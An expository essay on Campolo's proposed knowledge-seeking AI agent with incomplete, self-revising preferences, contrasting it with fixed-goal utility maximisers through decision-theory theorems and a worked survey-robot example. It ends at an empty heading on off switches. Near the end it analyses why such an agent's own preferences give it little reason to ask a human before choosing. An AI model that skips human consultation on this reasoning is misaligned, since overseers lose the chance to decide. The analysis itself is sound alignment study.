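# Incomplete preferences and self-revising goals in a knowledge-seeking agent, compared with fixed-goal designs

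## The knowledge-seeking agent and the fixed-goal design

The knowledge-seeking agent is a hypothetical artificial mind that starts with a single drive, to learn about the world, and works out the rest of its values as it learns. By contrast, the agent in textbook decision theory has a settled ranking of everything that could happen.

Michele Campolo, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act well by human standards), sketched the design in *Naturalism and AI alignment*, an essay dated 24 April 2021. He described it twice in a few lines of ordinary prose, first in terms of goals and then in terms of preferences.

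The agent's first aim is to gather knowledge, for example by building models that predict future events accurately. It can hold several goals at once, even if they conflict, and it can give itself new ones. Campolo called it a somewhat "messy" system, possibly closer to a human mind than to standard narrow AI.

The agent starts out preferring worlds in which it knows more, all else being equal, but it has no clear method for choosing between some pairs of world-states or whole world-histories. It also regards its own preferences as an ongoing problem and is willing to adjust them when it gets new information. Campolo compared this to growing up, since innate drives govern most of what newborns do, while adults act more on what they have come to think important.

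The phrase "no clear method" covers both lacking a ranking of two outcomes and lacking a procedure for acting without one. A robot at a fork has to do something, even if it only stands still. Any working version of the design therefore needs a choice rule, which Campolo did not supply, to pick an action when preferences do not settle the matter.

### From Scientist AI to an agent that acts on what it learns

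Campolo arrived at this agent by modifying a simpler one, which he called Scientist AI. Scientist AI is the artificial equivalent of a human researcher, and it only applies the scientific method to build accurate models of the world, such as theories of physics. He wanted it for an experiment in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether anyone can know them. One position in metaethics, epistemic naturalism, holds that people can learn what is right or wrong by observing the physical world, much as they learn scientific facts. The experiment would test this by letting Scientist AI study the world for a while, then searching its knowledge base for entries roughly like "pain is bad". Finding such entries would count in favour of naturalism, while finding none, or at most a record of human preferences, would count against it.

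That experiment doesn't require Scientist AI to care about what it finds. Scientist AI could believe that pain is bad without that belief affecting its conduct any more than its beliefs about electromagnetism do. The knowledge-seeking agent's knowledge also affects its goals.

Campolo admitted that he could not yet specify this connection. He wrote that the hard part would be to define "act according to what you believe is important" formally and in an unbiased way, with no specific values written in beyond the initial ones about knowledge. If the designer specifies what counts as important, the agent carries out the designer's values, but without any such specification it has no reason apart from curiosity to act on its many beliefs. In reply to readers, Campolo said that his description was far from the algorithmic level, and that he was claiming only that at least one such agent would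 turn out aligned if naturalism were true.

The agent still lacks a full definition. In a November 2021 follow-up, Campolo described its preferences as a partial order over world-histories, meaning a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked, and said he was working on a formal model. *Free agents* presented a toy model of a related agent in December 2023, but Campolo acknowledged in a comment he added in 2025 that it leaves many details underspecified.

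Campolo gave reasons to take the general design seriously before its details are worked out. Accurate knowledge is useful to any agent that faces a wide range of tasks. Believing that Tokyo is in China won't hurt someone travelling from Paris to Berlin, but it might hurt someone planning a long trip around the world. Agents built for other purposes may therefore acquire much the same knowledge as Scientist AI. Campolo also thought that future general systems might be hard to describe with a single fixed goal, and pointed to existing cognitive architectures designed to handle several conflicting goals. These are reasons to study the design, but they fall well short of showing that it would behave well, and one can study it without sharing Campolo's hope that it would.

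### Preferences, gambles and utility

In decision theory, an agent's preference relation ranks outcomes in pairs, with X ≽ Y meaning "X is at least as good as Y". If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, X is better. If both hold, the two are exactly equal. If neither holds, the two are unranked, and the pair is called a gap. Preferences are complete if they have no gaps and incomplete otherwise. They are transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z.

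Gaps in an agent's preferences make sense only if preferring is different from choosing. If preferring X to Y simply meant choosing X over Y, gaps would be hard to explain, since an agent that must act always chooses something. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices but is not the same as them. On that view, an agent can choose X over Y without having judged X better.

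Agents rarely know exactly what their actions will bring about, so the theory ranks gambles as well as outcomes. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, the probabilities adding up to 1. A utility function u assigns one number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU(G) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

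An expected-utility maximiser takes the available gamble with the highest EU. It may look arbitrary to assume that anybody's preferences boil down to one number per outcome. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the assumption follows from four conditions on preferences over gambles:

- **Completeness.** For any gambles G and H, either G ≽ H or H ≽ G, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If G ≽ H and H ≽ K, then G ≽ K.
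- **Continuity.** If G is better than H and H is better than K, then some mixture of G and K (G with probability p, otherwise K) is exactly as good as H.
- **Independence.** Dilute G and H with the same third gamble K in the same proportion, and the two mixtures stand in the same order as G and H did.

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains independence as the idea that an outcome which does not depend on the choice should not affect the choice. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function u exists such that G ≽ H if and only if EU(G) ≥ EU(H). As with a temperature scale, one can move the zero or change the size of the units, and the agent's preferences over gambles stay the same. The theorem shows only that the preferences can be represented this way, so an agent can satisfy the conditions without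 storing utilities or calculating with them.

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes theorems of this type as the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximise expected utility, because they derive it from constraints that look minimal and plausible. One of these constraints, completeness, is questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that many deny that rationality requires it. On their view, rationality constrains the judgements an agent holds but does not require it to judge every pair of options. Most decision theorists do add a weaker requirement, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, that preferences be coherently extendible. This means that it should be possible to fill in the gaps without breaking any condition that rationality does impose, transitivity in particular.

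Of the two unusual features of Campolo's agent, incomplete preferences put it outside the theorem, but goal revision does not. A utility function assigns each gamble a real number, and any two real numbers are either equal or ordered, so no single utility function can represent an agent that leaves even one pair of gambles unranked. Revision is compatible with the theorem because all four conditions concern preferences at one moment. An agent could satisfy them all on Monday and again on Tuesday with a different ranking, and it would then have a different utility function for each day.

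### The survey robot and the reef

A small example will make the differences easier to calculate. A survey robot maps the seabed around a coral reef. Two features of the result matter to it: k, the units of knowledge it gains, and i, which is 1 if the reef stays intact and 0 if the robot damages it. Three outcomes do most of the work:

- A = (3, intact)
- A+ = (4, intact)
- B = (6, damaged)

One version of the robot values outcomes at k + w·i, where the single weight w is the number of units of knowledge the robot would give up to keep the reef whole. An observer who knows w can work out the robot's whole ranking. At w = 4, the values are 7 for A, 8 for A+ and 6 for B, so the damaged reef comes last despite the extra data. At w = 1, they are 4, 5 and 6, so B comes first. The order changes at w = 2, where B ties with A+, and at w = 3, where B ties with A.

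Another version of the robot accepts every weight from 1 to 5. It holds a set of utilities, one function for each weight, and counts an option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. Because k + w·i is a straight line in w, it is enough to check the two ends of the range:

| Comparison | At w = 1 | At w = 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 5 against 4 | 9 against 8 | A+ is better |
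| A against B | 4 against 6 | 8 against 6 | Unranked |
| A+ against B | 5 against 6 | 9 against 6 | Unranked |

This robot will always give up less than one unit of knowledge to save the reef, and will never give up more than five. Between those limits it has no preference. Its preference for A+ over A is Campolo's starting preference for more knowledge, all else being equal. That preference doesn't rank A against B, because they differ in more than knowledge.

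The robot with gaps in its preferences treats each weight from 1 to 5 as an acceptable way of valuing the reef, not as a guess at one true weight. A robot that believed in one true weight, and thought every value in the range equally likely, could average them to 3. That would close every gap, since A and B would tie exactly and A+ would beat both. The first robot's preferences also pass Jeffrey's test, because any weight strictly inside the range gives a complete ranking that keeps every verdict the robot had already reached.

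### Changing plans without changing goals

In a fixed-goal design, the agent maximises one utility function, and nothing it learns can change that function. In *Free agents*, Campolo describes the prevailing approach to AI similarly, as optimising a metric that the designer specifies and that is "unaffected by the agent's cognition".

Such an agent can still change its behaviour a great deal. Suppose the robot with w = 4 can either go round the reef, which yields A+ for certain, or cross it, which yields 6 units of knowledge. The coral survives the crossing if it is hardy but not if it is brittle. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the coral being brittle, so the expected utility of crossing is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Going round has a utility of 8, so the robot heads for the reef.

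On the way, the robot's sonar picks up an echo that 90% of brittle reefs return but only 15% of hardy ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. This gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for brittle coral and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 for hardy coral, so the new probability of brittle coral is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12) = 0.6. Crossing is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, which is less than the 8 for going round, so the robot changes course.

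The robot's utility function is the same before and after the echo, with a weight of 4, though in everyday speech its goal has changed from crossing the reef to avoiding it. With that weight, turning is the better choice once the odds of brittle coral pass one half. The robot's own beliefs gave the echo a probability of only 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, but someone who knew the weight and those beliefs could have predicted that the robot would turn if this echo came back.

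A change of values can lead the robot to the opposite action on the same facts. Suppose the robot hears the same echo and arrives at the same probability of 0.6, but on reflection concludes that reefs matter less than it had thought, so w drops from 4 to 1. Crossing is then worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.4, against 5 for going round, so the robot carries on across the reef. To predict this, an observer would have needed to know the robot's revision rule, the procedure that takes old values and new information and returns new values.

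For the robot with a range of weights, crossing beats going round before the echo at every weight it accepts: 6.8 against 5 at the low end and 10 against 9 at the high end. After the echo, crossing is still better at the low end, 6.4 against 5, but worse at the high end, 8 against 9. The two options are now unranked, although the range is still 1 to 5. An observer who sees a decided agent become undecided therefore cannot conclude that its values have changed, because new facts can have the same effect.

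Calling an agent a fixed-goal maximiser is informative only if someone can write down its utility function before it acts, over features such as k and i that can be inspected at that point. Without this requirement, the distinction disappears, because a theorist can wait until any agent has finished acting and then write a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history it produced and 0 to all others. Every agent would then count as maximising a fixed goal, but nobody could use the function to predict anything.

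### Four designs

Gaps and revision are separate departures from the fixed-goal design. Either can occur without the other, which gives four kinds of agent:

| Preferences | Values | The design | Weight on the reef | What a forecaster needs besides the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Fixed | Standard maximiser | 4, permanently | The weight |
| Incomplete | Fixed | Agent with permanent gaps | Every value from 1 to 5, permanently | The range and the choice rule |
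| Complete | Revising | One utility function at a time, open to replacement | 4 today, perhaps 2 after reflection | The weight and the revision rule |
| Incomplete | Revising | Campolo's agent of 2021 | 1 to 5 today; the range may shrink or shift, or a new feature may join k and i | The range, the choice rule and the revision rule |

Campolo's later work could belong in the complete and revising row. The toy model in *Free agents* assigns a real number to every world-state, so any two states can be compared, and the agent's reasoning can change those numbers over time.

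People who find Campolo's agent hard to predict may be thinking of the gaps in its preferences or of its goal revision. Gaps make its current behavior harder to predict. Someone who knows all the robot's preferences still cannot tell whether it will end up with A or B without knowing its choice rule. Revision may not affect predictions of what the agent does today, but it can make predictions about next year wrong. This risk is greater the more the agent has left to learn, which could be a great deal for an agent whose first drive is to learn.

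## What it means for preferences to be incomplete

The survey robot has no preference between A (three units of knowledge and an intact reef) and B (six units and a damaged one). This is a gap in its preferences, though an observer might mistake it for a tie. An agent that maximises a single utility function can have ties but not gaps.

### The small-improvement test

The standard way to tell whether an agent finds two options equal or has incomplete preferences between them, which goes back to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now prefers it. A+ has one more unit of knowledge than A, so the robot prefers it to A, but the robot has no preference between A+ and B. If it had found A and B exactly equal, then by transitivity it would prefer A+ to B, so it can't have found them equal. The philosopher Caspar Hare calls such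 preferences insensitive to sweetening.

People seem to have such preferences too. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. If someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she prefers neither trading nor keeping what she has. Five matchsticks for two marbles would be a better offer, but she still has no preference between trading and not trading. In *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024), Patricia is choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker, and an extra $1,000 in salary doesn't settle her choice.

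The improvement has to be small, because a large enough one would make the agent prefer the improved option. For the robot, an intact reef with k units of knowledge is worth between k + 1 and k + 5, and B is worth 6. With more than five units, the intact reef is better than B at every weight the robot accepts. With fewer than one unit, it is worse at every weight. Anything in between is unranked against B. A has three units, so it would have to gain more than two to be better than B, or lose more than two to be worse.

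An observer who finds these two turning points can work out that the robot's weights range from 6 − 5 = 1 to 6 − 1 = 5. A robot with a single weight of 4 would have only one turning point, at two units, where the options tie.

This measurement relies on the robot reporting its judgements. If it has to pick an option at every step, its picks could look like a ranking it doesn't have. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes two ways around this problem. Experimenters can let people say they can't compare two options, or treat a pair as unranked if someone will pay a small price to put off the decision.

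Cailloux and Destercke also cite experiments in which people's preferences depend on how the experimenter asks. In one, Amos Tversky and colleagues described two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them directly, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and 12% gave answers that implied they preferred the complete one.

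Cailloux and Destercke count this as evidence of incompleteness because they define a preference as an attraction that survives irrelevant changes in presentation. On a looser definition, each person might have a complete ranking that changes with the question. The experiment is better evidence that people lack stable, complete preferences than that their preferences have gaps.

### Where gaps come from

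Several explanations of a gap are compatible with the same test result, and they disagree about whether learning more would close it.

One explanation for a gap is that the values involved have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2021) applies this idea to values such as liberty and equality. It distinguishes this from incomparability between options, where neither option seems at least as good as the other. A missing common measure doesn't always produce a gap. The entry also discusses James Griffin's notion of "trumping", in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. If an intact reef trumped knowledge, the robot would have no exchange rate between them, but it would still prefer A to B. A gap appears only if no such priority rule settles the comparison.

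Chang's own explanation is that there is a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls parity. *Parity and Comparability* divides her argument into three parts: some pairs of items stand in none of the usual three relations, these items are nevertheless comparable, and vagueness doesn't explain the cases. The second part relies on a chain of small steps. In the robot's case, the chain could start with an intact reef and no knowledge, which is clearly worse than B, and add a little knowledge at each step until it reaches A. If a small change in one respect can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then A is also comparable with B, and since A is neither better than B, worse, nor equally good, the two must be on a par.

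*Parity and Comparability* objects that the premise about small changes may assume what Chang wants to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chain exploits the vagueness of "comparable with", as the puzzle of the heap exploits the vagueness of "heap". The robot's preferences show how the premise could fail. With 0.9 units of knowledge, the intact reef ranks below B at every weight, and with 1.1 units it ranks above B at the highest weights, so a change of 0.2 is enough to create a gap. Chang could reply that real values have no such sharp boundary, but this would bring back the vagueness that Elson says the chain exploits. In any case, parity counts as a gap in the sense used here, because it leaves both A ≽ B and B ≽ A false.

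John Broome attributes apparent gaps to vagueness in the word "better", which is vague in the way "bald" is. Each precise way of using the word gives a complete ranking, as each of the robot's weights does. On Broome's view, one of A and B may well be at least as good as the other, with no fact about which. Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the small-improvement test can't distinguish this indeterminacy from true incomparability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* questions Broome's further claim that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, and offers a model that contains both.

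The remaining possibility is that the agent hasn't finished working out its ranking. It may lack facts, or it may not have thought hard enough about the facts it has. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) note in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* that a lack of information alone may leave a decision-maker not knowing which option to prefer.

An observer can also mistake their own ignorance for a gap in the agent's preferences. In an example from Cailloux and Destercke, options are scored on three criteria, and the only preference an observer knows is that a woman prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). Suppose also that when two options have the same score on a criterion, changing that score equally in both never affects her preference between them. The observer can then infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but not how she compares (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2), though she may have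 a firm view.

In another of their examples, the gap is in the preferences themselves. One option is at least as good as another if it scores at least as well on two of the three criteria and doesn't fall behind by two or more points on any criterion. With options (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), the first scores at least as well on only one criterion, and the second is two points behind on the last. Neither is at least as good as the other, and no further questioning would change that.

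More information reliably removes only the gaps that come from unfinished work or an observer's ignorance. If two options have no common measure or are on a par, the agent can know everything about both and still have no ranking. If "better" is vague, there is no hidden fact to discover, although the agent could decide to use the word more precisely. Lederman makes the related point that if Mira knew that neither option was better for her and that they weren't equally good, she would have a compelling reason to reject advice to form a preference.

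Campolo's phrase "no clear method for choosing" fits all of these explanations. Anyone who expects the gaps in the agent's preferences to shrink as it learns is assuming that most of them exist because the agent hasn't finished working out what it prefers.

### More knowledge, all else equal

The simplest formal model of Campolo's starting preference compares outcomes one feature at a time. For the robot, (k, i) ≽ (k′, i′) holds exactly when k ≥ k′ and i ≥ i′. This is a partial order that leaves some pairs unranked, including A and B.

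It also leaves many other pairs of options unranked, such as a million units of knowledge with a damaged reef and no knowledge with an intact reef. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, uses the same order as a starting point but calls it implausible for many applications, since it leaves two options unranked whenever choosing between them means trading one feature off against another.

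A ceteris paribus preference is one that holds "all else equal". In 2004 Craig Boutilier and colleagues gave a detailed account of conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which represent many such preferences at once and let one feature affect the ranking of another's values. Each feature is a node in a diagram, and arrows point to it from the features that affect its ranking. A table at the node ranks the feature's possible values for each combination of values of those other features.

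Suppose the robot must also choose whether to release the reef's location. It prefers to withhold the location if the reef is intact, to keep visitors away, and to release it if the reef is damaged, so that repair crews can come. All else equal, it always prefers more knowledge and an intact reef. A CP-net ranks one outcome above another when a chain of single-feature changes, each an improvement, leads from the worse to the better. At a fixed level of knowledge, such a chain runs from (damaged, withheld) to (damaged, released) to (intact, released). The network therefore ranks (intact, released) above (damaged, withheld), although no single table entry does.

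No chain connects A and B in either direction, however the location changes, because getting from B to A requires giving up knowledge, getting from A to B requires damaging the reef, and neither step is ever an improvement. A forecaster can therefore use a CP-net to see which outcomes the robot considers worse than others, but the CP-net doesn't quantify how much knowledge a reef is worth and can't be used to rank gambles.

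### The set-of-utilities theorem

The robot's range of weights lets it rank some options that the all-else-equal order leaves unranked. As the low end of the range approaches zero and the high end grows without limit, the robot's preferences approach that order. Narrowing the range to one weight gives a complete ranking. The range from 1 to 5 lies between these extremes, so it permits some trades of knowledge for coral but not others.

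Robert Aumann suggested in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, credits him and, later, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok with working out the approach in which probabilities are known and only utilities vary. For gambles over a finite list of outcomes, the theorem that Dubra and his co-authors proved in 2004 requires three conditions:

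- **Preorder.** Every gamble is at least as good as itself, and preferences are transitive.
- **Independence.** This is the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- **Closure.** If G₁ ≽ H₁, G₂ ≽ H₂ and so on, and the two sequences of gambles approach G and H, then G ≽ H.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

G ≽ H if and only if EUᵤ(G) ≥ EUᵤ(H) for every u in U

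This is almost the rule the robot already follows, except that some functions can score the two options equally. An option counts as better if at least one function scores it higher and none scores it lower. None of the comparisons between A, A+ and B depends on this difference.

The reasoning behind the theorem is geometric. By independence, whether G ≽ H holds depends only on the difference between the two gambles. For the robot, that difference is the change in expected knowledge and in the expected state of the reef. The differences that count as "at least as good", drawn as arrows from a single point, fill a wedge, or a cone if there are more dimensions. Moving from B to A is the arrow (−3, 1), which means losing three units of knowledge and saving one reef. It scores −3 + 1 = −2 at a weight of 1 and −3 + 5 = 2 at a weight of 5, so it lies outside the wedge. The opposite arrow also lies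 outside, so the pair is a gap. For every arrow outside the wedge, a straight boundary separates it from the wedge, and each such boundary corresponds to a utility function.

Completeness would require the wedge to contain at least one of every pair of opposite arrows. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, the wedge would then fill half the space. It would have only one boundary, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's single utility function.

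Dropping completeness also means giving up the earlier version of continuity, under which some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as any option between them. Suppose the better option is six units of knowledge with an intact reef, worth 6 + w, and the worse is no knowledge with a damaged reef, worth 0. B is worth 6, so it lies between them. A gamble that yields the better option with probability p, and the worse one otherwise, matches B when p = 6/(6 + w). This is 6/7 when the weight w is 1 but 6/11 when it is 5, so no single probability works for the whole range of weights. For any p between 6/11 and 6/7, the gamble and B are unranked.

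The agent also loses the guarantee that some option is at least as good as all the others. Several options may each have no better available alternative, and the set of utilities doesn't determine which of them to choose.

Two outcomes should be compared under the same weight, one weight at a time, rather than by their ranges of value. Under weights 1 to 5, A is worth 4 to 8 and A+ is worth 5 to 9. A+ is worth one unit more than A under every weight, so it ranks above A even though the ranges overlap.

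### When beliefs are imprecise too

So far the robot has had exact probabilities, but Nau also describes models in which beliefs are imprecise too. An agent can hold a set of probability distributions and a separate set of utility functions, and any distribution can be paired with any utility function. Or it can hold a set of specific pairs, each with its own probabilities and utilities, like a panel of advisers. Nau finds the first model natural when someone measures beliefs and values separately, but thinks it lacks a compelling basis in axioms. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave axioms for the set of pairs in 1995.

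Whether two options are ranked can depend on which combinations of probabilities and values are allowed. Suppose the robot is again choosing whether to cross the reef or go round it. Let p be the probability that the coral is brittle and w the value of keeping it intact. Crossing is worth 6 + w(1 − p) and going round is worth 4 + w, so crossing is better exactly when w × p is less than 2. Suppose p can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 and w anything from 1 to 5. If every combination is allowed, w × p ranges from 0.2 to 3, so some combinations favour crossing, others favour going round, and the options are unranked. If the robot instead has just two advisers, one with p = 0.2 and w = 5 and the other with p = 0.6 and w = 1, the products are 1 and 0.6. Both advisers favour crossing, so the robot prefers it.

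Sets of pairs are mathematically awkward. If two advisers both prefer one gamble to another, the average of their expected-utility scores also ranks that gamble higher, so adding the average to the panel doesn't change the panel's preferences. But the average may not match the scores of any possible adviser. Averaging the two advisers above gives the reef a weight of 2 if the coral is brittle and about 3.7 if it is hardy, as though the value of an intact reef depended on the kind of coral.

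Nau shows that, without completeness, the usual state-independence axiom guarantees only that the set representing an agent's preferences contains at least one pair of a probability distribution and a utility function that doesn't depend on the state of the world. He needs a stronger axiom to represent preferences by such pairs alone.

Nau also warns that preferences alone can't reveal an agent's true probabilities. From the decision whether to cross, an observer could learn only about the product w × p, which can be the same for a robot that thinks the coral is probably brittle and one that cares more about coral. Other choices could separate w from p if the robot valued the reef equally in every state of the world, but according to Nau no pattern of preferences can establish that it does.

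### The conflict over gambles

Lederman finds one consequence of the set of utilities hard to accept. Mira values extra marbles and matchsticks at a steady rate, at least in small numbers, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. He offers her a coin toss called the "Hard Game". On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either result to what she has now.

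It seems to follow that she shouldn't prefer the game either. Lederman's name for the principle behind this is Negative Dominance: if one gamble is better than another, some prize in the first must be better than some prize in the second. Yet he derives the opposite conclusion from independence and one further principle, that a gamble whose prizes differ in only one good is exactly as good as its average prize. In the following steps, each pair gives matchsticks first and marbles second, and (0, 0) is what Mira has now:

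1. A coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks is exactly as good as (0, 0), and so is a coin toss to win or lose four marbles. By independence, so is a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. Improve the two losing faces by adding four of the other good, so that they become (−4, 4) and (4, −4). The improved die is better than (0, 0).
3. Two of its faces, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), both give four marbles, so together they are as good as their average, (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), average (4, −2). The improved die is therefore exactly as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).

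That coin toss is the Hard Game. Mira must prefer it to what she has, even though she prefers neither of its prizes.

The robot faces the same puzzle if the reef can survive in part. Suppose it can have five units of knowledge and half the reef for certain, or a coin toss between A+ and (7, damaged):

| Option | At w = 1 | At w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five units and half the reef, for certain | 5.5 | 7.5 |
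| A+ | 5 | 9 |
| (7, damaged) | 7 | 7 |
| Coin toss between A+ and (7, damaged) | 6 | 8 |

Neither prize is better than the certain option at every weight, but the coin toss between them is. An observer who knows the range of weights can therefore predict that the robot will prefer the toss to the certain option, without knowing how it would choose between the certain option and either prize.

Anyone who represents an agent by a range of weights like the robot's has to give up Negative Dominance. The agent then prefers a gamble for some reason other than the merits of its prizes, and Lederman compares this to a fetish. He thinks vagueness could make it easier to accept, and the robot example shows how. A+ beats the certain option at any weight above 2, and (7, damaged) beats it at any weight below 4. So at every weight in the range, at least one prize is better than the certain option, but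 which one depends on the weight. Someone who thinks the gap is real, rather than just a vague comparison, can't use this explanation.

Lederman instead keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. In his theory, a gamble is worth its average prize if the agent can rank all the prizes against one another, but this isn't required of the Hard Game. He proves that the theory is consistent with Negative Dominance and with Stochastic Dominance, a widely accepted principle that favours gambles with better chances of good prizes. But in the version he uses for the proof, the die in step 1 is no longer exactly as good as what Mira has, though each of the two coin tosses that make it up still is. Lederman has no explanation for this and no simple utility formula for the resulting preferences. A forecaster could no longer just check the two ends of a range.

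Rejecting the principle about gambles on a single good doesn't help much either. Lederman shows that a set containing every utility function that never falls when Mira gets more of either good satisfies both independence and Negative Dominance. But under such a set, even a coin toss for matchsticks alone has no exact value. The conflict returns, even for someone who dislikes risk, if every such toss is exactly as good as some fixed number of matchsticks and every number between the toss's two prizes is exactly as good as some gamble.

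One could also conclude that rational agents don't have gaps. Tarsney and colleagues construct a similar conflict about the welfare of two people and present it as a general argument against incomparability. If Patricia's two careers are incomparable, Negative Dominance conflicts with the principle that a gamble with better prospects for everyone is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues say that people who still believe in gaps would most naturally give up Negative Dominance.

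Lederman considers his puzzle only weak evidence against gaps in preferences, because the difficulty may lie in how to value gambles rather than how to rank outcomes. That seems right, but an agent that acts under uncertainty still has to compare gambles. Building the robot on a range of weights makes its preferences satisfy independence, so it will prefer the coin toss.

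## How an agent chooses between options it has not ranked

The survey robot has no preference between A+ (four units of knowledge and an intact reef) and B (six units and a damaged reef), but if these are the only routes available, it will still take one of them or neither. Its preferences can rule out some options, but it needs a choice rule to select among the rest, and very different rules are consistent with the same preferences.

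An agent with a single utility function also sometimes needs a rule to break ties, but tied options are equally good by its own values. When an agent has not ranked two options, the choice between them can matter much more.

### Ruling options out

Maximality, the most permissive of the standard rules, lets an agent take any option unless it prefers another available option. Offered A, A+ and B, the robot rules out A and may take either A+ or B.

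The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe how it works when an agent's values conflict. The agent identifies the values that bear on the choice and considers every weighting of them that it hasn't ruled out. An option is admissible only if it is best under at least one of those weightings. A+ is best at a weight of 5 and B at a weight of 1, so both pass. A fails because A+ is better under every weighting.

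The two rules agree so far, but a third route separates them. Suppose the robot can also cut across one edge of the reef, which damages half of it and yields 4.8 units of knowledge. This option, C, is worth 4.8 + 0.5w:

| Option | At w = 1 | At w = 2 | At w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Coin toss between A+ and B | 5.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

C is better than A+ at weights below 1.6 and better than B at weights above 2.4. Neither A+ nor B is better than C across the whole range, so maximality allows C. But B is better than C below 2.4 and A+ is better than C above 1.6, so at every weight at least one of them is better than C. Levi's rule excludes C because it is never the best of the three.

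The argument against C is that it is not the best option under any acceptable way of valuing the reef. But neither alternative is clearly the one the robot should have chosen, because A+ would have been worse than C at one end of the range of values and B would have been worse at the other.

That defence fails if the robot can toss a coin. A toss between A+ and B is worth 5 + 0.5w, which is 0.2 more than C at every weight, so maximality now excludes C as well. More generally, if an agent can mix its options at any odds and values the mixtures by expected utility, any option that maximality allows is best under some weight in the range. The rules still give different results for someone who follows Lederman in keeping Negative Dominance. Neither prize in the toss is better than C, so on that principle the toss isn't better either.

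An agent using Levi's rule also has to consider the whole menu at once, because C is admissible against A+ alone and against B alone, but not when both are available.

When several options are admissible, Levi's agent turns to second-order values to choose among them. If those conflict too, it repeats the procedure with them. Suppose the robot's second-order value is saving battery power, and that C uses the least power and B the most. The robot takes C when offered either C and A+ or C and B. Offered all three, it takes A+, because C is no longer admissible. Exact ties aside, a robot that maximised one utility function and took C from both pairs would also take C from the three. These choices are an example of London and Mohseni's point that some choices under Levi's procedure fit no utility function.

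### Staying put, tossing a coin, asking

An agent can also keep what it already has. In the economist Truman Bewley's theory of choice with imprecise beliefs, the inertia assumption is that an agent leaves the status quo only for something better under every probability distribution it accepts. The assumption works the same way for a range of weights. A robot already heading for either B or A+ won't turn towards the other. A robot already heading for C will also stay on course, although Levi's rule excludes C when the robot chooses from all three.

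Inertia makes the robot's trade-offs between knowledge and the reef depend on where it starts. It won't damage an intact reef for fewer than five extra units of knowledge, but it won't give up more than one unit to restore a damaged reef. The designer also has to define the status quo, which isn't always obvious. For example, a robot that switches off its motors in a strong current may drift onto the coral.

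Randomising avoids this dependence on the starting point, but a range of weights doesn't determine the probability of choosing each option. A robot that takes A+ nine times out of ten respects its preferences as well as one that takes it half the time. How often the robot randomises also matters, because if it does so at every step, it may head for the reef, turn back and head out again, using up its battery. Randomising repeatedly can also expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it with something worse than it began with.

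The robot's own preferences may give it little reason to defer a choice between unranked options or to ask a person, although doing so looks cautious. Suppose that calling a marine biologist takes survey time that would have yielded 0.2 units of knowledge, and that she is equally likely to recommend A+ or B. If the robot simply follows her advice, the call is worth 4.8 + 0.5w, the same as C. Levi's rule excludes the call because, under any single weight, the robot already knows which option is best. Maximality allows the call only if the robot can't toss a coin instead, with no loss of survey time.

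The call is more valuable if the biologist knows something about the reef or can help the robot work out what it values. Waiting helps most if the robot has only lacked time to reconcile its values. It helps less if the values have no common measure, or if the agent could put a price on something but thinks it wrong to do so, a case that London and Mohseni add. Kantians, for example, think it wrong to put a price on a person. A designer may still want the robot to ask in all these cases so that a person decides, but would have to build that in as a rule.

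### Agents with complete preferences and their off switches

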